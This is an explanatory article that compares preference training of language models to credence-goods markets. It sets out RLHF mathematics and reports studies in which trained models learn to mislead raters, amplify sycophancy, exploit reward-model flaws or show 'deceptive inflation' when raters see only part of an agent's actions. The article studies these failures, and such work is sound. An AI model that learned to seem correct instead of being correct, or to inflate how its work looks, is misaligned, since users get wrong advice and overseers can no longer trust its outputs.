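# Training on human preferences when raters cannot judge expert quality

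## Credence goods and preference training in brief

Preference training is a method of fine-tuning a language model toward answers that people prefer. A rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and developers use many thousands of these choices to adjust the model. Suppose a tenant who moved out two months early asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit. In one answer, the model concludes that the landlord may, and cites a statute. In the other, it concludes that the landlord may not, cites a different statute, and adds a draft letter. Both answers read well, and the rater has never studied law and has only a few minutes to decide. The rater still has to pick one, and the choice enters the training data in the same form as a housing lawyer's would.

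Some raters are in roughly this position, judging answers they cannot check. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report about contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic who rate the output of Google's Gemini models. The contractors had previously been allowed to skip prompts far outside their expertise. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question sent to someone with no scientific background. Under new guidelines, contractors "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the expertise. Google replied that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and help it measure how well its systems work. The episode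 therefore doesn't show that any model was trained on these ratings.

Economists have studied the buyer's version of this problem for half a century. They call a good or service a credence good when the buyer cannot tell, even after buying it, whether it was the one they needed.

### Search, experience and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson sorted goods by when buyers learn their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before paying. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the example of clothes, which a shopper can inspect in the store. Buyers learn the quality of an experience good, such as a bottle of wine, after paying. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, with repair services as a typical case.

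Credence goods differ from goods like wine in more than how long buyers need to judge them. A wine drinker always gets more out of a better bottle and, given the prices, knows which quality to ask for. Dulleck and colleagues describe the value of a credence good to the consumer as constant whenever the quality is sufficient. A car owner, for example, gains nothing from a bigger repair than the car needs, and does not know in advance how big a repair that is. Afterward, the owner can see whether the car runs but, if it does, cannot tell whether the garage did the right repair or a needlessly large one.

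Some economists also use the term for goods such as organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, where buyers know what they want but can observe neither what they get nor the benefit from it. A rater's situation falls between the two senses. The rater knows to look for a correct answer but does not know what a correct answer to the particular question would contain. The rater also usually doesn't learn what happened to the tenant who followed the advice, whereas the car owner at least finds out whether the engine starts.

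### One repair, three ways to cheat

A car keeps stalling because its fuel pump is failing. The owner, who knows nothing about engines, takes it to a garage, where the same mechanic diagnoses the fault and sells the repair.

- **Undertreatment** means supplying less than the need requires. The mechanic cleans a filter and leaves the pump alone. The owner gets a bill and a car that still stalls, so the time and material were pure waste.
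- **Overtreatment** means supplying more than the need requires, at a cost that exceeds the added benefit. The mechanic replaces the whole engine. The car runs, exactly as it would have with a new pump, and the owner does not perceive the difference except in the price.
- **Overcharging** means charging for more than was supplied. The mechanic replaces the pump, which is the right repair, and also bills for a filter that nobody changed.

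Overcharging moves money from the owner to the garage without wasting parts or labour. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, still count it as a source of inefficiency in the long run, because people who remember high bills put off repairs and medical check-ups. They also cite a US Department of Transportation survey that estimated that more than half of car repairs are unnecessary.

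Dulleck and Kerschbamer's article begins with the everyday advice to ask a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. An old pump in the trunk is evidence that the mechanic removed one, which guards against overcharging. But only a customer who can recognise a broken pump can tell from it whether the replacement was needed. The article then derives conditions under which sellers choose prices that give them no reason to cheat. One of these conditions is that the customer can verify the work or hold the seller liable for an inadequate repair.

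All of this has plausible counterparts in text. A model's answer can miss the one statute that decides the tenant's case, bury the two lines that answer the question under pages of precautions the tenant doesn't need, or falsely state that the model checked the current law. But a rater doesn't pay for the answer. The closest equivalent to payment is the rater's preference, so how well the analogy holds depends on how training uses that preference.

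### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The usual form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a standard recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. The recipe has three steps and starts from a language model that has already learned, by imitating examples, to answer questions instead of just continuing text.

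**Collecting comparisons.** Developers take a set of prompts, sample two or more answers to each, and ask raters which answer is better. For InstructGPT, they used about 33,000 prompts at this stage. The answers preferably come from a recent version of the model in training, so that raters judge the kind of text it produces. Lambert's intuition is that such data works so well because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. This is hard to dispute for a polite email, but it is uncertain for the tenant's question.

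**Fitting a reward model.** A reward model predicts which answer raters will prefer. Usually it is a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such scores into the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

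Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons, where $y_c$ is the answer the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. If the chosen answer leads by one point the loss is about 0.31; if it trails by one point the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the other direction.

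In the deposit example, if 73 out of 100 raters choose the answer with the draft letter, the best fit for that pair scores it about one point higher than the other answer. The arithmetic is the same whether they chose it for its legal content or for the letter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states that the score represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator is using, and that scores are underdetermined outside the range of answers the data covers.

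**Optimizing the policy.** The policy is the language model being trained, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. In the last step the model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) \Big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

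Here $\pi$ is the policy, $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over answers written by the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero if nothing has changed. The developer sets $\beta$, which determines how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

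Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy for what they want, and a policy that optimizes a proxy hard enough ends up producing answers that score well but are not good. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, which limits exploitation of the score but also limits real improvement. In the standard set-up, the reward is one number for the entire answer, so if a long and otherwise sound reply to the tenant gives the wrong deadline for a claim, the reward does not indicate which sentence is wrong.

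Direct preference optimization, a widely used alternative from 2023, solves the same optimization problem without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, so it depends just as much on the raters' choices.

### What counts as quality

"Quality" has meant several things so far. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates them into three reward functions, each of which assigns a number to a question-answer pair.

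True quality, $R^*$, is how good an answer is by the standard the developer cares about, such as correctness. Establishing it takes something like a panel of experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. Judged quality, $R^{\text{human}}$, is how good the answer seems to an individual rater, given that rater's time and knowledge. The third function, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the reward used in training. In most pipelines this is the reward model's prediction of judged quality, because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much.

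One of their experiments, on writing programs for difficult coding problems, illustrates the distinction. A program's true quality was whether it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Its judged quality was the verdict of a computer science or electronic engineering student who had ten minutes and could run the code. In a pilot study, the students relied on simple tests of their own, about 2.4 per program. The researchers had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so they imitated this habit by setting $R^{\text{train}}$ to 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

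This crude stand-in correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. A reward that tracks people this closely can therefore be a good model of their judgment but a mediocre measure of correctness. Wen and colleagues found that training on rewards of this kind raised human approval while barely raising correctness.

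Collecting more comparisons brings the reward model's predictions closer to judged quality, but it brings them closer to true quality only to the extent that raters' mistakes are random and cancel out. If most raters without legal training trust the answer with more citations, adding a thousand more such raters will make the reward model better at predicting that trust.

### Where preference data still counts

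In early 2023, RLHF received most of the attention in post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable one, but it no longer does. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert treats preference tuning as one of three methods. The others are instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the result, for example against a test suite for code or a known solution in mathematics.

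Published recipes combine imitation, preference training and verifiable rewards. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, uses about a million examples for imitation, then about a million preference pairs, then verifiable rewards on roughly ten thousand prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied far more on verifiable rewards to train its reasoning model R1, but the last stage used preference reward models for general requests alongside verifiable rewards for reasoning problems. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model. Lambert finds that training methods still vary widely between laboratories.

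*From Approximation to Emergence* lists expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as other sources of preference labels. Human comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and according to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF skip them and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. In the deposit example, AI feedback would help only if the AI judge is more accurate about the law than the rater was.

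Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Raters compare whole answers, though, so the credence problem is larger than it would be if they judged only tone, which takes no legal training. If a rater prefers the second reply to the tenant because it is warmer and includes a letter, that choice also counts in favor of its reading of the statute, and an ordinary comparison does not record the reason for the choice.

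## When an expert seller is honest: the economic model

A garage that could cheat unnoticed has no reason to if an honest repair is just as profitable. The 2006 model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer shows when sellers will choose prices that meet this condition.

Economists had been modelling credence goods for three decades by then, and their results conflicted. In some models sellers mistreated every customer, in others they mistreated only some, and in others they were honest but customers paid for repeated diagnoses. In a 2001 working-paper version of the article, Dulleck and Kerschbamer complained that similar-looking models often contradicted each other. They proposed a single, simple model of a market in which sellers are honest as long as a few conditions hold. Most of the earlier results reappear when one or more of those conditions fail.

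### Who moves when, and who knows what

The buyer has a problem that is either minor or serious. A cheap service solves only the minor problem, while an expensive service solves both. A solved problem is worth $v$ to the buyer, whichever service solved it, and an unsolved one is worth nothing. The game then runs as follows:

1. Each seller posts a price for the cheap service and a price for the expensive one, and cannot change them later.
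2. The buyer sees the prices and decides whether to visit a seller, and which.
3. The seller diagnoses the problem and recommends a service.
4. The buyer accepts or refuses, if still free to refuse.
5. The seller performs a service and charges one of the two posted prices.

The buyer knows only that the problem is serious with probability $h$. The seller finds out in step 3 which problem it is, and is never wrong. Both sides know $v$, $h$ and what each service costs the seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that letting buyers know sellers' costs is "a very strong assumption", but their result for services that buyers can verify depends on it. They also assume that a seller who would earn the same from the right and the wrong service supplies the right one, and that buyers expect this. A slight feeling of guilt about cheating would lead the seller to make the same choice.

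Buyers can work out afterwards what they needed and what they received in only one case, when a serious problem got the cheap service.

Sellers are honest in this market under three conditions. First, all buyers have the same $h$ and the same $v$. Second, buyer and seller are committed, meaning that the buyer goes through with treatment by the seller who made the diagnosis. This is a reasonable simplification for a broken part inside a gearbox, where finding the fault is most of the work. Third, there is either verifiability or liability. Under verifiability, the buyer can confirm which service the seller performed, so the seller cannot perform the cheap one and bill for the expensive one. Under liability, the seller must solve the problem, so a serious problem always gets the expensive service.

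### The same market under three rules

Dulleck and colleagues chose a set of numbers for a laboratory version of this market. Erlei (2025, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*) and Erlei and Meub (2026, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*) later had language models take part in it. The calculations in these two papers are the easiest to follow.

Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer has a problem that is serious with probability 0.5, and solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. The cheap service costs the seller 2 and the expensive one costs 6. Prices are whole numbers. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6, and a seller without customers gets nothing. If every buyer received the service they needed, the average cost would be 4 and the average gain would be $10 - 4 = 6$, or 24 across the four buyers. Prices only divide this gain between buyers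 and sellers.

**No institution.** Suppose the buyer can neither verify the service nor hold the seller liable. Then the seller earns most by always performing the cheap service and always charging the higher of its two prices. Buyers expect this. They ignore the lower price, which they will never get to pay, and reckon with a service that works half the time. If the higher price is $p$,

$$\text{buyer: } 0.5\,(10 - p) + 0.5\,(0 - p) = 5 - p, \qquad \text{seller: } p - 2$$

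Buyers come only if $5 - p$ is at least 1.6, so the highest whole-number price they accept is 3. A seller who charged 2 would earn nothing, the same as with no customers. At a price of 3, the buyer gets $5 - 3 = 2$ on average and the seller gets $3 - 2 = 1$. The market produces 12 in total, half of what it could, and every buyer with a serious problem pays 3 for a service that does not solve it.

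Under verifiability, the seller has to charge for the service it performed, so it earns the markup, which is the price minus the cost. Whatever the diagnosis, the seller will perform the service with the larger markup. A buyer who knows the costs can tell from the price list which service that is.

| Price of cheap and expensive service | Markups | What the seller does | What the buyer gets on average |
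|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 1 and 0 | always the cheap service | $0.5 \times 10 - 3 = 2$ |
| 2 and 7 | 0 and 1 | always the expensive service | $10 - 7 = 3$ |
| 3 and 7 | 1 and 1 | the service the buyer needs | $10 - (0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 7) = 5$ |

A seller who charges equal markups earns $3 - 2 = 1$ on the cheap service and $7 - 6 = 1$ on the expensive one, and so has nothing to gain from a false diagnosis. This seller attracts all the buyers from any competitor whose markups differ, and the market produces the full 24. A discount on the expensive service can hurt buyers. If the seller cuts its price from 7 to 6, performing it is no longer profitable, and the buyer's average gain falls from 5 to 2.

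**Liability.** Now the buyer cannot see which service the seller performs, but the seller must solve the problem. A minor problem gets the cheap service, because the expensive one would cost 4 more and bring in no more money. The seller again charges the higher price every time, so only that price matters:

$$\text{buyer: } 10 - p, \qquad \text{seller: } p - (0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 6) = p - 4$$

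Competition brings the price down to 5, which leaves the buyer with $10 - 5 = 5$ and the seller with an average of $5 - 4 = 1$. The seller makes 3 on each minor problem and loses 1 on each serious one. Erlei and Meub classify this as constant overcharging, since a seller may post a lower price for the cheap service and never charge it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer treat it as one uniform price for both services. The payments are the same under both descriptions, and a buyer who expected to pay 5 loses nothing.

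If verifiability and liability both hold, the markups need not be equal. The seller can no longer undertreat, so service is honest as long as the markup on the cheap service is at least as large as the markup on the expensive one. Prices of 3 and 7, 4 and 6, or 5 and 5 all lead to honest service at an average price of 5.

A seller whose services buyers can verify has reason to be honest even without competition. If a single seller posts prices that lead it to perform the expensive service every time, buyers will pay at most 8, and it earns 2. If its prices lead it to always perform the cheap service, they will pay at most 3, and it earns 1. With equal markups it can charge 6 and 10, an average of 8, and earn 4. Buyers foresee the waste and pay less, so the seller earns less when its prices tempt it to cheat. A single seller keeps most of the gain from honest service, while four competing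 sellers pass most of it on to buyers, but the service is honest in both cases.

In theory, therefore, verifiability and liability work equally well. In laboratory experiments, Dulleck and colleagues found that liability worked much as predicted, but verifiability barely helped.

### The fraud depends on what the buyer can see

Honest prices remove the motive to cheat. Suppose instead that something outside the model has fixed the prices at 3 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, and a buyer has a minor problem. An honest seller earns $3 - 2 = 1$. A seller who performs the expensive service earns $8 - 6 = 2$, and one who performs the cheap service but bills for the expensive one earns $8 - 2 = 6$.

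If the buyer cannot see the work, the seller will overcharge by billing for a needless service without performing it, because performing it would cost the seller 6 and the buyer would pay the same either way. If the buyer can see the work, the seller can no longer overcharge, and the most profitable choice is overtreatment, which means performing the needless service. Dulleck and Kerschbamer therefore say that overtreatment is a problem only where overcharging is not feasible. A car owner who asks for the replaced part may prevent the mechanic from billing for a repair that was never made, but still end up paying for one the car didn't need.

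When the problem is serious, the seller can also undertreat and overcharge the buyer at once. If the buyer can neither see the work nor hold the seller liable, the seller earns 6 by performing the cheap service and billing for the expensive one, compared with 2 for the honest service. If the buyer could verify which service was performed, the cheap service would earn only 1, so at these prices the seller would treat a serious problem correctly.

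Much of the disagreement in the earlier literature came from different assumptions. Economists who assumed liability, often without saying so, found overcharging, while those who assumed verifiability found overtreatment and undertreatment. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, observe that theorists still assume one or the other to keep the market from breaking down. In their own model, services are verifiable, and when someone other than the seller sets the prices, total welfare is highest in the outcomes with equal margins and full disclosure.

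Taxi rides come close to having both protections, because the meter records time and distance and the passenger pays on arrival. Drivers can still gain by taking detours, but a fixed charge at the start of each ride reduces this temptation by rewarding them for many short trips. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) cites a field experiment in which about 45% of drivers took at least a short detour and 11% overcharged. Some of the overcharging came from made-up surcharges or a manipulated meter, so verifiability in a real taxi is only partial.

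### What goes wrong without each condition

**Customers who differ.** No market strictly meets the condition that customers are alike. This matters little under competition, which keeps prices close to cost, but a seller with market power can profit by giving honest advice to only some customers.

Suppose a single seller of verifiable services has two customers. One has a serious problem with probability 0.25, the other with probability 0.75, and the seller does not know which is which. To serve both honestly, the seller can charge at most 5 for the cheap service and 9 for the expensive one, which earns it 3 from each customer, or 6 in total. It can earn more by offering two price lists. The first has equal markups and high prices, 7 and 11. The second has lower prices, 3 and 8, but everyone can see that its markups will lead the seller to perform the expensive service every time.

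The low-risk customer would pay an average of 8 under either list, so is willing to take the honest one. The high-risk customer would pay an average of 10 for honest advice, so takes the bargain. The seller earns 5 from the low-risk customer and 2 from the high-risk customer, 7 in total. The high-risk customer gets an unneeded expensive service whenever the problem is minor. The seller can't offer the high-risk customer cheaper honest advice, because the low-risk customer would switch to it.

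Dulleck and Kerschbamer see a similar pattern in computer retail, where some buyers get advice from a specialist dealer and others choose from a warehouse's limited selection. If customers differ in how much they value a solution, rather than in their risk, the less profitable group is undertreated.

**Customers who can leave after the diagnosis.** Freedom to walk away sounds like a protection, but it can undo the uniform price. Under liability, customers with minor problems pay 5 for a service that costs 2, and the surplus covers the loss on serious problems. Now let a rival offer to fix minor problems only, for 3. A customer who tries the rival first pays 3 half the time. The other half, the customer moves on to a seller with the uniform price and pays 5 plus the cost of a second visit, $d$. The average is

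$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (5 + d) = 4 + 0.5d$$

which beats the uniform price of 5 as long as $d$ is below 2. The remaining sellers soon notice that everyone who reaches them has a serious problem. They lose 1 on each and have to raise the price to 7. Customers then pay $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (7 + d) = 5 + 0.5d$ on average. Every customer still gets the right service, but half of them pay for two visits, and nobody has gained anything in return. Car repair shows some of this specialisation, with backyard garages for small jobs and certified dealers for everything.

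If sellers cannot set their own prices, for instance because of a legal rule, they may overcharge instead. A seller who honestly tells a customer that the problem is minor earns a small but certain profit, because the customer will accept the recommendation. A seller who falsely says the problem is serious earns more if the customer believes it and nothing if the customer leaves. In equilibrium, honesty and lying earn the same profit on average. Sellers lie some of the time, and some customers who are told their problem is serious go to a second seller.

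With verifiability, Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that sellers stay honest even if customers can leave. Each service can then sell for close to its own cost, so there is no cross-subsidy for a rival to undercut. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an exception in a later model by Fong and colleagues, where customers can refuse a verifiable service and solving one problem may create more surplus than solving the other. If solving the serious problem creates more surplus and that problem is likely enough, the seller recommends the expensive service to everybody in the most profitable equilibrium.

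**Neither verifiability nor liability.** The example without any institution showed universal undertreatment at a price of 3. That market exists only because a solution is worth as much as 10. If it were worth 7, a service that works half the time would be worth 3.5, and buyers who get 1.6 by staying home would pay at most 1.9. There would be no trade, because the cheap service costs the seller 2. Honest sellers charging 3 for the cheap service and 7 for the expensive one would leave these buyers with 2 on average, more than they get at home. But buyers have no reason to believe such a price list when the seller can perform the cheap service and charge 7.

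### What the model assumes away

Equal markups signal honesty only to buyers who know the seller's costs. If a garage finds a way to do the expensive repair for 4 instead of 6, its prices of 3 and 7 still appear to include a markup of 1 on each repair. Its actual markups are 1 and 3, so it will recommend the expensive repair to everyone. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a 2016 model by Hilger in which buyers cannot distinguish between two types of seller, each better at one of the two services. Honesty would require each type to post its own equal-markup prices, but one type would then always profit from copying the other's prices and cheating. There is therefore no equilibrium in which all sellers are reliably honest.

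Dulleck and Kerschbamer end their article with a more practical doubt about equal markups. Suppose a car needs either a new fuse or a new engine. A garage with idle mechanics would have to earn as much on the fuse as on the engine, and they doubt that customers would accept that markup. A fully booked garage needs only to earn the same profit per hour on both jobs, which is easier to achieve. Many garages do charge a uniform hourly rate with standard times for each job, which they see as possible evidence of equal markups. They half-seriously advise customers to look for an expert with a long queue.

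The basic model also assumes that the seller diagnoses every problem correctly and without effort. Real experts differ in skill, and a careful diagnosis takes time that the customer may not be able to observe. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set both problems aside because they are less specific to credence goods, not because they matter less. The effort of diagnosis is a particular problem when markups are equal, because a seller who earns 1 on either service has no reason to cheat but also no reason to put effort into finding out which service the customer needs.

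Finally, the services in the model differ only in degree, and the expensive one does everything the cheap one does. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note that undertreatment and overtreatment are well defined only in markets like this. When the wrong service is a different kind of service, they call it mistreatment. An answer that applies the wrong statute to the tenant's deposit leaves the problem unsolved, as undertreatment does. But the seller in the model undertreats to save 4 on the service, and that motive cannot explain the wrong answer if it took as much work to produce as the right one.

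## What preference training optimizes when raters cannot verify

If preference training leads to something like undertreatment, one possible cause is selection, because training reinforces whatever raters approve of, including the mistakes they miss. Cost savings cannot be the cause, since a language model saves no costs by giving a wrong answer.

1. A rater sees features of an answer, such as its length, its tone and the statutes it cites, but not its true quality.
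2. The reward model learns to predict the judgments that raters form from these features.
3. Optimization makes the policy produce more of whatever the reward model predicts that raters will approve.
4. Where errors are hard to see, a model may learn to seem right more easily than it learns to be right.

The first three premises imply that training optimizes judged quality. The fourth explains why true quality may not rise along with it.

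The conclusion is an approximation, because the policy trains against the reward model, not the raters themselves. Wen and colleagues point out that a policy can also exploit flaws that only the reward model has. If the reward model overrated some stock phrase, for example, the policy might repeat it in every answer, and the reward would rise while raters' opinion of the answers fell. People who read those answers would notice the problem and reject them, but they would accept an answer that exploits the raters' own weaknesses.

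### A plain correct answer against a polished wrong one

A constructed example shows how the steps fit together. In the deposit dispute, suppose the plain answer is correct and the landlord may keep the money. The polished answer, with the draft letter, is wrong. A rater spots the error with probability 0.3 and then always chooses the correct answer. A rater who misses the error goes by appearance and chooses the polished answer 80% of the time. These numbers are hypothetical, but the taste for polish is familiar: the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a preference for fluent wrong answers in its list of common errors in preference data. The correct answer wins

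$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

of the comparisons. The reward model expresses this as a difference between two scores, $\ln(0.44/0.56) \approx -0.24$, so the correct answer trails by about a quarter of a point.

The policy that maximizes the training objective has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study why trained models agree with users' false beliefs. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $w$ is the share of comparisons that the correct answer wins, then

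$$\text{odds after training} = \text{odds before training} \times \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the model starts out giving each answer half the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. After training, the odds of the correct answer are $(0.44/0.56)^{10} \approx 0.09$, so the policy gives it about 8% of the time, even though the raters were split almost evenly.

| Chance that a rater spots the error | Correct answer wins | Trained policy gives the correct answer |
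|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 8% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.45 | 56% | 92% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 99.9% |

The tipping point is the detection rate $d$ at which the two answers win equally often. Solving $d + 0.2(1-d) = 0.5$ gives $d = 0.375$. Raters just above and just below this rate differ little in their ability to spot errors. Raters who spot 45% of errors still miss most of them, yet the policy they train is right 92% of the time.

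A smaller penalty moves the policy further from the correct answer. With $\beta$ at 1, the policy would reproduce the raters' split and give the correct answer 44% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.05, it would give the correct answer less than 1% of the time. The starting model also matters. In the example, a model that starts out giving the correct answer 90% of the time falls to 45%, while one that starts at 99% falls only to 90%. Shapira and colleagues likewise find that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model already assigns high probability to its answer whatever the user believes. They also caution that the formula describes an ideal optimum, which real training only approaches.

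### More labels from the same raters

More comparisons help the reward model estimate the raters' preferences more accurately, but in the example the raters prefer the wrong answer, so extra data makes the correct one less likely to come out ahead. After a hundred comparisons of the two answers, the correct one still has about a one-in-ten chance of being ahead by luck. After a thousand, the chance is below one in ten thousand.

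Random mistakes, by contrast, cancel out. Suppose that raters who miss the error choose at random instead of favoring polish. The detection rate is still 0.3, but the correct answer now wins $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 65\%$ of comparisons. The trained policy gives it 99.8% of the time, because the amplification that previously worked against the correct answer now favors it. Raters can therefore miss most errors and still train an accurate model, provided their mistakes do not systematically favor one kind of answer. If raters who miss the error choose the polished answer 60% of the time instead of 80%, a detection rate of 17% is enough for the correct answer to win more than half of comparisons.

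*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post about the UK AI Security Institute's work on debate between models, makes the same distinction. Asking people the same question more often deals with noise in their answers, but an oversight method has to ask them different questions where they are systematically wrong. A taste for polish is only one source of such errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers working conditions that systematically shift raters' state while they compare answers, and argues that this shift can pass into the reward.

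Labels from different raters can change the result. If a fifth of the labels in the example came from housing lawyers who always spot the error, the correct answer would win 55% of comparisons, and the trained policy would give it about 89% of the time. The lawyers would need to supply only about 11% of the labels to reach the tipping point.

The reward model starts as a copy of a language model, so it may contain more legal knowledge than the raters have. On easy questions, which raters judge well, it might still learn that they want correct answers, and then apply that standard to questions they cannot judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) counts this kind of generalization as one of the two leading approaches to tasks that people supervise badly. Developers can't directly measure performance on the hard questions, so they would have to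 predict whether it works. Ordinary preference training also includes raters' labels on the hard questions, which work against this generalization.

### When the better answer also looks better

People who understand a subject often explain it more clearly, and a model that knows the law can usually write an answer that is both polished and correct. If the starting model sometimes gave the tenant such an answer, raters would compare it with a wrong answer that was equally polished. Raters who spotted the error would choose the correct answer, and the rest would have no reason to prefer either. As in the coin-toss case, training would then heavily favor the correct answer.

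So seeming right is easier to learn than being right only when the model seldom finds the correct answer or when the correct answer is hard to make attractive. The tenant's question may be an example of the second case. If the landlord is entitled to keep the deposit, an honest reply has less to offer, because it can't include a draft letter demanding the money back.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They used questions that included a user's false belief, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, agreement with the false belief became more common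 on the questions where the reward favored it and less common on the others.

A weak correlation between reward and quality does not always lead to bad results. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that, however low the correlation between a proxy and the true reward, there is at least one environment in which maximizing a suitably penalized version of the proxy yields the best policy under the true reward. The proof shows only that such an environment exists, so it gives developers no assurance about any particular model.

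A good average can also hide a change in the kind of errors that remain. Suppose the model has a third answer to the tenant's question, with an error so blatant that 90% of raters spot it. The correct answer beats this one in 92% of comparisons, and after training the blatant error almost never appears. The subtle error, which 30% of raters spot, now makes up most of the errors that remain. A developer who checked only for blatant errors would wrongly conclude that training had fixed the model. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same pattern in AI-written research, because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look.

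### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters discussed so far could read the entire answer but could not tell whether it was right. When a model works on a computer, a rater may not see everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case mathematically, using the example of an assistant that installs software and a rater who sees only a log.

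A run $s$ is everything that happens in one attempt, and $G(s)$ is its true value. The rater sees what the run displays, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the run to be worth $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$, the average true value under that belief. For a policy $\pi$, $J(\pi)$ is the average true value of its runs and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ is their average judged value. Lang and colleagues prove that, if a given run always displays the same thing, training on unlimited comparisons favors the policies with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. The result covers both direct preference optimization and training with a separate reward model.

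They then split the rater's mistake about a run into two parts, overestimation and underestimation:

$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

A bar over either symbol denotes its average over a policy's runs. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar{E}^{+}$ and looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar{E}^{-}$ and is truly worse, because it gives up too much to correct an unfavorable impression. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

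Their main theorem concerns a policy that training would choose although it is not truly the best. Compared with any truly best policy that training would pass over, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any single run, at least one of the two errors is zero, so their difference equals $G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)$. Averaging over runs gives

$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi) - \bar{E}^{-}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

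The chosen policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, so its quality must be overestimated more, or underestimated less, than the best policy's.

This arithmetic applies whatever the reason for the rater's misjudgment. As long as training maximizes judged value, it also covers a rater who reads all of the tenant's answer but does not know the statute. The theorem does not establish how often training goes wrong or how badly. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a quantitative version. For a worse policy to look best, the error in its favor must exceed the error in favor of the best policy by at least the true difference in value between the two policies.

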